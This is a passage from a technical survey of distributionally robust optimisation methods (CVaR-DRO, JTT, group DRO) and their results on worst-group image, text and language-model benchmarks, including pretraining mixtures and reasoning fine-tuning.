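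*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) described this conflict before DORO. Methods for noisy labels favor examples with low loss, while methods for rare classes favor examples with high loss. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) takes the first approach. It uses a candidate set like those in DRO but searches it for the distribution with the *lowest* loss, so that examples with suspect labels get less weight. DORO combines this search with DRO's search for the highest loss, and must assume that the low-loss search does not also reduce the weight of rare groups.

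#### Trimming in survival models

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends the same two searches to models that predict how long patients will survive. The usual loss for these models compares each patient who dies with everyone still under observation at that time. A patient's contribution therefore depends on the other patients' weights, and sorting individual losses no longer solves the problem. The algorithm instead uses gradient steps to adjust two sets of weights. It adjusts the first set to lower the loss, keeping each weight at most 1/(1 − ε) times the original. It adjusts the second set to raise the loss, keeping each weight at most 1/α times the corresponding weight in the first set. When each example's loss doesn't depend on the other examples, the method reduces to CVaR-DORO.

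In a simulation with 3,000 training patients, 90% belonged to a majority group, 8% belonged to a minority group and 2% were outliers. Performance was measured by the C-index, the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order (0.5 is chance). A standard model's C-index was stable but only about 0.55 on the worse-off group. At α = 0.1 without trimming, the robust model's C-index fluctuated widely. Trimming 5% stabilised it and raised the worst-group value to about 0.70. That 5% was larger than the outliers' share and smaller than the minority's, which a developer with real data could not check.

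Kim and colleagues also used two medical data sets. They added outliers by reversing the predicted risks of a few high-risk patients, and chose the settings without group labels. With linear models on breast cancer data, the robust model had a worst-group C-index of 0.61, compared with 0.57 for chi-squared DRO and 0.50 for a standard model. On the other data set, the three values were 0.63, 0.63 and 0.62, and the robust model predicted survival probabilities less accurately than the standard model.

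#### Using the inputs

The inputs might separate the two sets of 20 examples, though the losses alone can't. Waterbirds on land all have a land background, whereas images with random label errors have nothing in common. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) uses this difference by letting the search give high weight only to sets of examples that a simple rule can pick out.

A second, small network does the search. It takes each example's label and the main network's features for that example, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Training raises the weights of examples whose loss is above η and lowers the rest, with a penalty that keeps the weighting rule simple. Training alternates between updating the two networks.

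The constrained version of CVaR-DRO had better worst-group accuracy than ERM and CVaR-DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, both with added random label errors and without them. On CelebA, it reached 80.9% on the worst group, compared with 64.7% for CVaR-DRO and 88.4% for group DRO, which uses group labels. Of the tenth of examples it weighted most heavily, a larger share belonged to the true minority than under CVaR-DRO.

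With this restriction, the guarantee no longer covers every subpopulation of a given size, because it excludes groups that no simple rule describes. The restriction also relies on label errors being random. If annotators always mislabel the same kind of image, a simple rule can find those images too, and *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* acknowledges that the model would then memorise the mistakes.

#### Using the course of training

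Some evidence suggests that random label errors do less damage than this account implies. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trained sets of networks that give extra weight to high-loss examples, on CIFAR-10 photographs with 10% or 20% of the labels replaced at random. These networks did better than ones that gave extra weight to random examples and ones trained without DRO. The proposed explanation is that the loss on a mislabelled example varies erratically during training, whereas the loss on an under-represented group stays high, so the search for high-loss examples selects the group more consistently.

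The comparison used test images from outside the training distribution, not rare groups within it, so it doesn't directly contradict the COMPAS results. The explanation also can't hold for every model, because a classifier that learns the true class without memorising the wrong label will keep a high loss on that label throughout training.

#### Using trusted data

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* uses a small validation set with reliable labels. At every step, the algorithm chooses the weights on the training examples that would most reduce the loss on that set. An example with a wrong label loses weight because learning it makes predictions on the validation set worse, while a rare example gains weight if learning it improves them. This works only if the validation set contains the rare group, so someone must already know enough about the group to include it.

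Other recent work avoids the conflict by combining outlier removal with protection against a different kind of shift. *Robust Learning via Nested Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Huang, Lei and Shi, 2026) first reduces the weight of suspicious examples and then guards against changes to the inputs, such as rotated images. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) takes a similar approach for Wasserstein sets and generalised linear models. When a fraction ε of the data is corrupted, its efficient algorithm estimates the true robust objective to within an error of order √ε, the same power of ε as in DORO's basic guarantee.

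## Experiments on image and text classifiers with known groups

In most tests of CVaR-DRO on neural networks, researchers take data with known groups, train the model without the group labels, and then use the labels to measure its worst-group accuracy. They usually also run group DRO, which uses the group label of every training example. Most studies still use group labels on validation examples to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. On Waterbirds and CelebA, using these validation labels made more difference than switching from ERM to CVaR-DRO.

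### Just Train Twice and the 2021 results

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, compared CVaR-DRO with a simpler method of their own, called JTT. They used Waterbirds, hair colour in CelebA, sentence pairs in MultiNLI and toxic comments in CivilComments. JTT has four steps:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited time (60 passes through the data on Waterbirds, one on CelebA).
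2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies. These are the *error set*.
3. Copy each of them many times (100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA, six on the text tasks).
4. Train a new model with ERM on the enlarged data.

Like CVaR-DRO, JTT needs no group labels in training and gives extra weight to examples that a model gets wrong. CVaR-DRO picks these examples again at every step, but JTT picks them only once.

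These were the worst-group test accuracies, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
| CVaR-DRO | 75.9% (96.0%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| JTT | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

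CVaR-DRO improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by about three points on Waterbirds and CivilComments and by 17 points on CelebA, but did not improve it on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy on CelebA was 13 points lower than ERM's. Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA far more and lost less than three points on average. JTT had higher worst-group accuracy than CVaR-DRO on all four tasks.

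The experiments used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and every method had group labels for validation. The group DRO scores on the first three tasks come from Sagawa and colleagues, who used a version that pushes the training loss of small groups lower. Models on CivilComments are scored on 16 overlapping groups, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. Group DRO can't train on overlapping groups, so it was trained on four broader ones.

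### Which examples received the extra weight

To find out why CVaR-DRO did so much worse than JTT, Liu and colleagues stopped its training at intervals and counted how many of the α-fraction of examples with the highest loss came from the group on which ERM did worst.

On Waterbirds, that group is the 56 waterbirds on land. The best setting was α = 0.2, so the tail held 959 images. At some points in training it included as few as a fifth of the 56. JTT's error set, by contrast, contained 87.5% of them throughout. They made up 19% of the error set, while their share of CVaR-DRO's tail moved between about 1% and 10%. (The upper figure can't be exact, since 56 images are at most 5.8% of 959.)

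On CelebA, α was 0.00852, exactly the share of the smallest group, blond men. The tail therefore had as many images as the group, 1,387, and a perfect search would have selected exactly that group. Only about 13% of the tail were blond men. This was some 15 times their share of the data, but the tail still left out about 87% of the group. JTT's error set had about the same concentration of blond men but was ten times as large, with roughly 14,000 images, so it included nearly 95% of them.

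On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the tail shrank steadily as training went on.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the CVaR objective may be too conservative, because the hardest examples often come from other groups, and that the set of hardest examples changes too much between training steps. The first conclusion is consistent with the loose theoretical bound on group losses.

The values of α tried may also have limited CVaR-DRO's performance. The composition of JTT's error set on Waterbirds implies that it had about 257 images. JTT trained on 100 copies of each, which gave each image about 16 times its weight in ordinary training. CVaR-DRO allows that much weight only if α is about 0.06 or less, but the smallest value Liu and colleagues tried on Waterbirds was 0.1, so CVaR-DRO could not weight these images as heavily as JTT did. This can't fully explain the results, because on CelebA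 JTT's multiple is just under 10, which α = 0.1 allows, and the α that did best on the validation data was far smaller.

With that smaller α, the tail of each 128-image CelebA batch was about one image. A tail this small makes the gradient very noisy and the estimate of CVaR too low, as the analysis of mini-batches showed.

#### Rare labels as well as rare groups

JTT succeeded partly because its error set included many waterbirds on water, even though these images follow the spurious correlation. They made up about half of the error set, 2.4 times their share of the training data. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so the first model tended to guess "landbird". When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

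They also used the true group labels to give extra weight only to images that contradict the shortcut. This reached 75.9% on Waterbirds, the same as CVaR-DRO, and 57.2% on CelebA, lower than CVaR-DRO.

Swapping every image in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the total weight on each group mattered more than which images were chosen. CVaR-DRO's search doesn't directly control each group's weight, because it ranks individual examples by their loss.

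On CivilComments, JTT worked much like simply balancing the two classes. Every group of toxic comments was about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and every group of non-toxic comments was at most a tenth as common. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the classes does about as well as group DRO on this task. JTT's lead of nearly nine points over CVaR-DRO is therefore weak evidence that it is better at finding hidden groups.

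### What happened when JTT kept changing its error set

To test whether the changing set was to blame, Liu and colleagues made JTT behave more like CVaR-DRO. They trained the first model as usual, but then recomputed the error set from the final model's own mistakes every K passes through the data. The results on Waterbirds were:

| Passes between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
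|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary JTT) | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |

Frequent updates clearly hurt performance. The researchers retuned all the settings for each row, so the drop doesn't come from using settings that suit only a fixed set. A likely reason is that images leave the set once the model has learned them and lose almost all their extra weight, so the model can gradually go back to relying on the shortcut.

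Updating the set every 50 passes gave a higher score than never updating it, so the experiment does not show that a fixed set is best. Updating every 20 passes gave a lower score than updating every 10. The table has no error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues ran this test on only one data set.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the reason for CVaR-DRO's low score. Even when JTT updates its set every ten passes, it keeps the same set for about 750 batches, while CVaR-DRO makes a new selection in each batch. JTT also trains on the examples outside its set, whereas CVaR-DRO doesn't train on those outside its own. In addition, JTT selects all the examples the model misclassifies, while CVaR-DRO selects a fixed fraction. A more direct test would start from CVaR-DRO and freeze its tail after a few passes. Changing weights aren't a defect in themselves,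 since CVaR-DRO reaches its optimum on convex problems with weights that change at every step.

### Newer results when test groups are missing from training

A different team, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, ran CVaR-DRO on a wider range of image tasks. In several of them, some or all of the test groups never appear in training:

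- Waterbirds-95% is the ordinary data set. In Waterbirds-100%, every training image has the matching background, so two of the four groups are missing.
- Spawrious asks for one of four dog breeds. In its six versions, each breed appears in the test images against backgrounds that it never had in training.
- MetaShift asks for cat or dog. The training cats are on sofas and beds, and the dogs are with other objects, such as cabinets or surfboards. All the test animals are on shelves.
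- SpuCo Dogs has a background that matches the label in about 95% of the training images.

These were the worst-group accuracies:

| Data set | ERM | CVaR-DRO | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95% | 64.9% | 73.1% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| Waterbirds-100% | 46.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% | 56.5% |
| Spawrious, average of six | 64.9% | 62.5% | – | 68.3% |
| MetaShift, average of four | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.5% | – |
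| SpuCo Dogs | 54.5% | 56.3% | 50.4% | 83.8% |

On Waterbirds-95%, CVaR-DRO scored eight points higher than ERM, but its score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points between runs, compared with 1.5 for ERM. Both had an average accuracy of 90.7%.

The gain on Waterbirds-100% is harder to explain. The training set has no waterbirds on land, so CVaR-DRO can't have helped by giving them more weight. It may have given more weight to images with an unclear background, where the bird itself is the better clue, but Liu and colleagues (2025) did not examine this. Group DRO lost its advantage here because it could only balance the two groups in which the background matches the bird.

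CVaR-DRO's average on Spawrious combines gains of about three points over ERM on two of the six versions with losses of 2.4 to 9.9 points on the other four. On MetaShift, it was slightly worse than ERM in the two versions with the mildest shifts and slightly better in the two with the largest. Neither pattern suggests that CVaR-DRO reliably protects against new combinations of object and background. This is to be expected, since the method only reweights existing examples.

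SpuCo Dogs is CVaR-DRO's clearest failure because the training data includes the rare groups and was sufficient for group DRO to reach 83.8%, 29 points above ERM. CVaR-DRO improved on ERM by less than two points.

Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a method for the cases with missing groups. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to locate the bird or dog in each picture, and bases its predictions on features of that part. This gives the model information about the task that reweighting the training images cannot provide. The method reached 79.7% on Waterbirds-100% and averaged 82.9% on Spawrious.

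### SubpopBench and the effect of a different baseline

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already compared 20 algorithms, including CVaR-DRO, on 12 data sets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. Its benchmark, SubpopBench, separates four problems that other studies often mix: spurious correlations, rare attributes, rare classes, and attributes absent from training. After training more than 10,000 models, Yang and colleagues found that existing algorithms help with some of these problems but not others.

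Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, reprint the SubpopBench scores for five data sets and add their own runs on ColorMNIST, a set of coloured digits. The worst-group accuracies are:

| Data set | ERM | CVaR-DRO | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 75.5% | 72.0% | 78.6% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 64.1% | 70.0% | 89.0% |
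| MetaShift | 82.6% | 84.6% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 68.7% | 64.3% | 70.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| ColorMNIST | 30.9% | 30.9% | 65.2% | 73.1% |

This version of MetaShift is easier than the one above. CVaR-DRO beat ERM on four of the six datasets but did worse on MultiNLI, where its average accuracy also fell from 80.9% to 75.1%. Group DRO beat CVaR-DRO on all six.

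CVaR-DRO's scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are nearly the same as in 2021. On CelebA, it scored 64.4% then and 64.1% here, but its lead over ERM shrank from 17 points to 1.5 because ERM's score rose from 47.2% to 62.6%.

CVaR-DRO and JTT also changed order. JTT had won on all four tasks in 2021, but here CVaR-DRO was ahead on Waterbirds, MetaShift and CivilComments. Regularisation strength is probably one reason for the change on Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues (2021) chose an L2 penalty of 1 for JTT, 10,000 times the one they used for ERM, and 0.1 for CVaR-DRO. The search ranges that Park and colleagues list, which follow SubpopBench, don't include the L2 penalty. Group DRO also scored lower on Waterbirds in SubpopBench, at 78.6% instead of 91.4%, and Sagawa and colleagues had found that it needs strong regularisation or early stopping.

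JTT may also have suffered on CelebA because its first model trained for too long. That training should stop before the model learns the exceptions, and in 2021 one pass through the data was enough. The SubpopBench ranges give the first model at least a fifth of all the training steps, or about four passes with the default batch size. JTT's score on CelebA varied by ten points between runs.

#### Coloured digits with wrong labels

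Results on ColorMNIST are easier to explain than those on the other tasks because Park and colleagues know exactly how the data is generated. The model has to tell zeros and fours from fives and nines. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit predicts the recorded label 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label in 80% of the training images, but this link is reversed in the test images. A model trained with ERM relies on colour because it is the better predictor in training, and so it fails on the test images.

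CVaR-DRO did no better than ERM, which the earlier results on label noise explain. In this training set, even if the model uses both shape and colour, the less likely label occurs in 20% of cases. As in the earlier example with 80% positive labels, a model that hasn't memorised the labels then does best at any α up to 0.4 by giving each label a probability of 50%, so the objective doesn't favour shape over colour. About four fifths of the search range for α, measured on its logarithmic scale, lies below 0.4.

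JTT avoids this because its first model mostly misclassifies the 20% of images whose colour doesn't match the label. Copying those images breaks the link between colour and label, so shape becomes the better predictor.

### Choosing the settings without group labels

All these scores rely on validation examples with group labels. Liu and colleagues (2021) measured how much the labels contribute by choosing the settings a second time, for the highest average validation accuracy. Worst-group test accuracy fell sharply:

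| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR-DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

The comparison leaves out an ERM model chosen by average accuracy. The nearest substitute is Sagawa and colleagues' ERM with standard settings, which scored 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. CVaR-DRO without any group labels was two points better than this on Waterbirds and five points worse on CelebA. The two studies trained their models differently, so small gaps mean little, but these results show no sign that CVaR-DRO protects unlabelled groups as it is supposed to.

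Choosing settings by average accuracy usually led to weaker regularisation and longer training. The network could then fit nearly every training example, and the choice of objective made little difference, as in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. With validation labels, the developer can thus pick a good α and also see the need to keep the network from fitting everything.

JTT needed few group labels, though someone still had to know which groups to label. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 120 images, its worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%, but it dropped to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set, 993 images, was enough. Liu and colleagues (2021) did not repeat this test for CVaR-DRO.

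#### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst *class* works surprisingly well. This method needs only class labels, which every labelled validation set already has.

The Waterbirds validation set, though, makes it easier to detect a classifier that relies on the background. It splits each bird type evenly between land and water, so a classifier that looks only at the background gets half of each class wrong. If the validation set had the training proportions, the same classifier would get 95% of each class right, and worst-class accuracy would not reveal the problem. A developer who doesn't know about the shortcut has no reason to balance the set this way.

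Even with group labels, a validation set with the same group proportions as the training data may have too few examples of rare groups to measure accuracy on them reliably. If the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images had the training proportions, only about 14 would show a waterbird on land. An accuracy of 75% measured on 14 images has a standard error of nearly 12 points, which is larger than the gap between JTT and CVaR-DRO in 2021.

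Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO, but not CVaR-DRO, with scarce training and validation data that both contained the spurious correlation. With so few minority examples, choosing models and settings became unreliable. They also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of which pixels influenced each prediction, but this worked poorly when features were complex or groups were very small. CVaR-DRO would not need these groups for training, but choosing its models and settings would be just as unreliable.

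### Errors and small samples in the test data

The Waterbirds dataset mislabels three species of landbird as "waterbird", an error that earlier researchers had reported. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) shows how this can distort results. The paper made the task harder by restricting the waterbirds on land to waterfowl in training and to seabirds in the test. Because of the mislabelling, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was higher on this version (91.7%) than on the ordinary data (90.6%). With the labels corrected, group DRO scored 94.1% on the ordinary data and lower on the harder version.

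That correction adds 3.5 points, slightly more than CVaR-DRO's advantage over ERM on Waterbirds in 2021. Jo and colleagues did not test CVaR-DRO, but correct labels would probably help it more than they would help group DRO. CVaR-DRO can single out the mislabelled images, whereas group DRO can only raise the weight of the whole group. The errors also affect the scoring, since a model that correctly calls one of these birds a landbird is marked wrong.

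Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an ERM model on Waterbirds images with the background removed, which left no shortcut, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6%. JTT, group DRO and several other methods score higher than that on the full images. The researchers suspect that years of work on the same benchmark have produced methods that fit its peculiarities. CVaR-DRO scores only 73.1%, well below the ERM model, so the difficulty of recognising the birds can't explain its low score.

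CelebA's test set has only 180 photographs of blond men, so CVaR-DRO's 1.5-point lead over ERM in SubpopBench amounts to fewer than three photographs. Repeating the training with new random seeds doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run is tested on the same 180 photographs. The 17-point lead in 2021 amounts to about 31 photographs and is unlikely to be an accident of the test set, but it depends on how well the researchers tuned ERM.

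### When badly served users leave

The size of each group is fixed in all these benchmarks, but it may depend on the model in a product that people can stop using. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues studied this case in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They assumed that users are more likely to leave when the model's loss on them is high, and that the developer retrains on the data of those who stay.

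Suppose a service has 950 majority users and 50 minority users, and that each month 10% of the majority and 40% of the minority leave. After three months, about 693 and 11 remain, and the minority's share has fallen from 5% to 1.5%. ERM now gives the minority even less weight, so its loss rises and more of its members leave. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that ERM can make an initially fair model unfair in this way.

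DRO can interrupt the cycle by limiting the loss of every sufficiently large group at each round, without knowing who belongs to it. In the example, CVaR-DRO at α = 0.05 covers the minority in the first month, but if the minority's share of users then shrinks at all, it falls below α and the guarantee no longer applies. The developer would have to set α somewhat below the minority's share from the start.

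Hashimoto and colleagues used a chi-squared set instead of CVaR. In their text-autocompletion experiment, minority users were more satisfied with a model trained this way than with one trained by ERM.

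## Experiments with language models and other pretrained models

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the token that came next. Text has no natural unit to treat as one example, unlike Waterbirds, where each example is a photograph. The search can reweight tokens, sentences, topics, whole data sources or the prompts in later training, and the worst case depends on which of these it reweights. Most of the recent experiments use group DRO or another candidate set, so their gains are not evidence for CVaR-DRO.

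### From sentences to topics

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, began with a failure of ERM. A small language model they trained on Yelp reviews reached a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 32 words. When they added nine news sentences to the training data for every review sentence, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43, although the model still trained on just as many reviews.

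CVaR-DRO over single sentences made the perplexity on reviews far worse. At α = 0.2, it was above 80 whatever the mix of news and reviews. The worst fifth of the sentences can consist entirely of garbled ones, which are unlike any text the model will be used on. Mislabelled images cause the same problem for classifiers.

Oren and colleagues instead used *topic CVaR*, which is the group-level CVaR described earlier with topics as the groups. They sorted the sentences into ten topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, which clusters text by the words that tend to occur together.

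Some topics are also harder to predict than others, so topic CVaR, like minimax regret, subtracts a baseline from each topic's loss. Ideally, the baseline would be the lowest loss any model could reach on that topic. That loss is unknown, so the researchers instead used the loss of a simple model, fitted to each topic, that predicts each word from the word before it. This estimate is too high, but that does no harm if the error is the same for every topic. Without a baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews.

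The algorithm keeps a running average of each topic's loss, sorts the topics by that average, and multiplies each sentence's gradient by its topic's weight divided by its topic's share. The algorithm was unstable at small α, so Oren and colleagues kept α at 0.2 or above and each topic's multiplier at 0.1 or above.

When reviews made up 10% of the training data, topic CVaR lowered the perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ERM, which was about half the increase that the added news had caused. It also lowered the perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. A version given labels for which sentences were reviews did only slightly better, so the automatic topics were good enough here. But news and restaurant reviews use very different words, and a subtler subpopulation might not match any topic. When the training data contained only reviews,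 the caution was unneeded, and α = 0.2 raised the perplexity by only about 2 points.

### Choosing what to pretrain on

Four years later, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used a worst-case search to choose the training data for a much larger model. Their method is group DRO, with data sources such as Wikipedia, web pages and GitHub as the groups:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of sources.
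2. Train a second small model with group DRO. Its loss on a source is the amount by which it does worse than the reference model, counting only the tokens on which it does worse. At each step, every source's weight grows exponentially with this excess loss.
3. Average the weights over the whole of this training run.
4. Train the large model with ordinary ERM on a mixture with those average weights.

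The final model is therefore not a DRO model. The approach resembles first finding the least favourable mixture and then training on it, although the average weights need not match that mixture.

On the Pile, a collection of 22 sources, the search raised the share of one set of web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion, so the search used only 8% as much computation as the final training. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained on the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

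Perplexity fell on all 22 sources, even those the search had almost removed from the mixture. CVaR-DRO usually improves the tail but worsens the average. Here both improved, because the default mixture was inefficient. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, while training on text in between helps the model on other sources.

The weights were less stable than the main result. With small, 1-billion-parameter models, the search favoured a different collection of web pages. On a second data set, the first round of the search did no better than equal weights, and it took a second round to match weights that developers had tuned on the test tasks. In the small-scale tests described earlier, MixMax's mixtures did better than DoReMi's.

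### Group DRO for mathematical reasoning

After pretraining, developers often improve a model's mathematics with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method of this kind, the training signal for answer j to prompt i is its reward compared with the other answers to the same prompt:

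$$A_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. If one answer in four is correct, the signal is 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. GRPO treats all prompts alike and samples the same number of answers for each.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, January 2026) changed this in two separate ways. Both start by grouping prompts by difficulty. For each prompt, the method tracks how often at least one of eight answers has recently been correct, and sorts the prompts into bins by that rate. A prompt moves to another bin as the model gets better at it, so nobody has to label the prompts by difficulty.

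The first method, Prompt-GDRO, changes how much each bin counts. At every step it computes the bin's average loss $\bar\ell_b$ and updates a score and a weight:

$$S_b \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,S_b + \beta\,\bar\ell_b, \qquad \omega_b = \exp(\eta\, S_b), \qquad A_{ij} \leftarrow A_{ij}\cdot\min\{\omega_b,\ \omega_{\max}\}$$

The score is a moving average, and β sets how quickly it reacts. In practice, the method also clips the score to a fixed range. A larger η makes the weights more unequal (η here is a sharpness setting, not the CVaR threshold). The method is a softened form of group DRO, because every bin keeps some weight, whereas exact group DRO would put all the weight on the worst bin. The corresponding objective exceeds the worst bin's loss by at most (log B)/η for B bins. The method isn't CVaR, because it has no tail fraction that limits each bin's weight in proportion to the bin's size.

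The second method, Rollout-GDRO, leaves the weights unchanged and generates more answers per prompt in some bins than in others, keeping the average at four. To get the least noisy gradient from a fixed total number of answers, the number per prompt should be proportional to the square root of the bin's variance, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many answers per prompt.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with ordinary GRPO as the baseline. The table gives the share of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct:

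| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are between 5 and 7.4 percentage points. The paper's figures of 9% to 13% are relative increases. Average accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark also rose, from 50.6% to 63.2% for the smallest model with Prompt-GDRO and from 73.5% to 76.2% for the largest. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of its run, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice.

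These gains are in overall performance. Panaganti and colleagues also measured worst-group accuracy in a smaller test with the MATH problems. Single-answer accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a class-based version of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

It is also doubtful that Prompt-GDRO protects the hardest prompts. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, all its rewards equal their mean and every signal is zero, so a larger weight changes nothing. A bin's loss also differs from its failure rate. The signals for each prompt average to zero, so when the model has just written its answers, the loss is only a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In training, the largest weights shifted to bins where the model already succeeded 60% to 90% of the time. The method seems to work by finding prompts that the model can currently learn from, which is useful but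 different from guaranteeing performance in the worst case.

### Worst-case weights in preference training

Developers also train models on human preferences. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), each example is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO is a form of ERM because it weights every comparison equally.

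*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) adds three kinds of protection to DPO, none of which is CVaR. The first reweights groups of comparisons towards the worst group, within a limit on how far the weights can move from the training proportions. The second is a Wasserstein set that lets the numerical representation of each prompt shift slightly. The third allows for some wrong preference labels. Jian and Yang also tested each one alone.

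The groups were six clusters of similar prompts and responses, and their proportions changed at test time. Group weights made almost no difference, although this is the kind of shift they should handle best. With group weights alone, worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 76.8% on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and stayed at 83.4% on a Llama model with 1 billion. On the Qwen model, shifting the prompts alone reached 80.4%, and all three protections together reached 81.7%, so most of TPO's advantage there came from the Wasserstein part. Perhaps the clusters did not really compete with each other, which would leave little for reweighting to improve.

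Searching over single comparisons has the familiar problem with wrong labels. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, work with a KL set, which limits the relative entropy between the new weights and the old. Its worst-case weights grow exponentially with the loss, so a few mislabelled comparisons could dominate. Their method, DoRA, first trains classifiers to estimate how much the responses in each example resemble ones that people preferred, and turns the result into a score h. The weight of an example with loss ℓ is then

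$$q \;\propto\; \exp(h\,\ell/\lambda)$$

With λ = 1, an example with a loss of 3 gets a factor of about 20 if h = 1, but only 1.8 if h = 0.2. Adding DoRA to DPO raised a Llama model's win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% on a data set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A Mistral model's win rate rose only from 74.8% to 75.4%, which is within the reported variation. A method designed for flipped labels reached 77.8%. Even the Llama result doesn't show how much DRO itself helped, because DoRA adds the classifiers and the worst-case weights at the same time.

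Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply DRO to much smaller units. They cut each response into up to eight spans, at tokens to which the model had assigned low probability, and give more weight to the spans with the highest loss. One version uses a KL set, and the other uses the standard-deviation approximation to a chi-squared set.

DRO raised accuracy on MATH-500 by up to 4.4 points over the same training without it, and training took 16% to 17% longer. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the KL version scored 40.5%, compared with 37.8% without DRO, but plain supervised fine-tuning also scored 40.5%. On HumanEval, another coding benchmark, the KL version lost 2.4 points and the chi-squared version gained 0.6.

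### Rare prompts and rare answers

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, which raises a question that hardly comes up with classifiers. The tail can consist of prompts on which the model does badly on average, or of the occasional bad answers to an otherwise easy prompt. With x for a prompt, y for an answer and ℓ for the loss, these are

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \text{ over } x \text{ of } \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha \text{ over } y \text{ of } \ell(x,y)\big]$$

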